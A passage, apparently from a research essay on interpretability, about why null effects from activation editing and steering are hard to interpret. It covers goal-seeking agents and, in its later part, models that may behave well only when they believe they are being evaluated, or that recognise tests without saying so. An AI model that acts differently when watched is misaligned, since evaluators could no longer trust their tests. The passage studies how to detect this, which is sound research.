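In the coin example, the real coin is still in the east, so an agent can recover the coin's location from the camera image and walk to it despite the researcher's interference. A good coin-seeker might well do this, so if the probes show the old location returning, the null effect is hardly evidence against the goal of reaching the coin.

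### Partial repair and mixed goals

Repair usually cancels only part of an edit's effect. McGrath and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, because compensation below 100 percent leaves a signal to measure. But researchers have to look at the logits as well as the action. Suppose the intact agent favors east over west by 2.0 logits, and the edit would reduce this margin by 4.0 without repair. If later layers restore 70 percent of the loss, the margin falls by only 1.2 and the agent still favors east by 0.8. Its most likely step hasn't changed, but if it chooses only between east and west, the probability of stepping east has fallen from 88 to 69 percent.

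Such a signal shows that the coin's location matters, but not how much. An agent that cares only a little about the coin could show the same shift with no repair at all:

| Test | Strong goal, 70% repaired | Weak goal, no repair |
|---|---|---|
| Edit alone | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Edit with the repairing components frozen | −4.0 | −1.2 |
| Real coin moved west | −4.0 | −1.2 |

Moving the real coin is the better of the two follow-up tests because the researcher doesn't need to know which components do the repairing. There is also nothing to repair, since the image and the representation agree. When the researcher edits the representation instead, complete repair can make the resulting shift disappear, and repair that overshoots, as it sometimes did in Pythia-410M, can reverse it.

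Averages over many runs are also ambiguous. If the agent turns west in 30 percent of mazes, the edit may have worked completely in some and failed in others, or the agent may pursue the coin only under certain conditions. The mouse that sought both the cheese and the corner shows that agents can have mixed goals. The language model agent of Arghal and colleagues may be another case. In grids where the key was useless, it still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves took it toward the key. So researchers can't assume that a partial effect comes from a strong goal masked by partial repair.

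### How recent studies interpret null effects

Arghal and colleagues cautiously concluded from their null effect that no single layer they tested controls the choice of action, and that the relevant information is probably spread over several. Their design supports this interpretation. They used only pairs of grids in which the agent chose a correct move both times and no move was correct in both, so the agent's action always changed when the real grid did. With this positive control, the 456 actions that stayed the same after the edits couldn't mean that the agent ignored the goal's location.

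They also ran a control in which the correct action was the same in both grids, and the agent's action didn't change in any of the 144 runs. They take this as evidence that the replacements don't damage the model, but it is fairly weak evidence, since copying activations from a run with the same answer should preserve that answer.

In other recent studies, researchers edit a model's belief about whether it is being tested, to find out whether it behaves well only when observed. A null effect may only mean that the model still believes it is being tested, though it is tempting to conclude that its good behavior doesn't depend on being watched. On MMLU, Donnelly and colleagues' vector had about 9 percent of the effect of the "not an evaluation" prompt. If an edit reached the decision only 9 percent of the time, a null effect in the earlier calculation would lower a suspicion of 0.5 to just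 0.48.

Some of these edits do change behavior. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write Python type hints (labels for kinds of data) more often in evaluations than in deployment. Steering the trained model with a vector taken from the model before this training made it behave in evaluations as it would in deployment. The researchers could tell that the edit worked because they had trained the behavior in. Interpreting a later null effect would require this kind of calibration, although this example covers only one behavior.

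Researchers have no such calibration for a behavior that nobody deliberately trained. *Tim Hua's Shortform*, a collection of forum posts, describes how Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release to reduce its awareness of being evaluated. The model mentioned less often that it was being tested, and in some cases it gave misaligned responses more often. Those increases are informative, but where steering produced no increase, the model may have been well behaved, or it may still have recognized the test without mentioning it.

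Averaging over models could also create a misleading null effect. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) steered several models toward and away from test awareness and found significant effects on safety that differed between models. According to Donnelly and colleagues, even the direction of the effect varied, so reporting only the average could hide large changes that cancel out.

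Donnelly and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, in which adding or removing statements of test awareness in a model's reasoning had at most small effects on its answers. This may mean that awareness has little effect on these models' answers, but a model could also recognize the test again from the prompt, which stays the same when the statement is removed.

What a model writes is also an unreliable measure of what it recognizes. When the UK AI Security Institute asked after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 percent of evaluations, compared with 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6 mentioned unprompted that it was being evaluated in only 2.3 percent of cases, compared with 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5.

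Reading the belief from activations doesn't yet solve this. Donnelly and colleagues tried three families of methods for predicting from earlier activations whether their model would write the symbol. The best method in each family had a median AUC between 0.63 and 0.72 across four datasets, where guessing gives 0.5. With readings this inaccurate, a researcher who steers a model and sees no change in its behavior can't tell whether the model stopped believing it was in a test.
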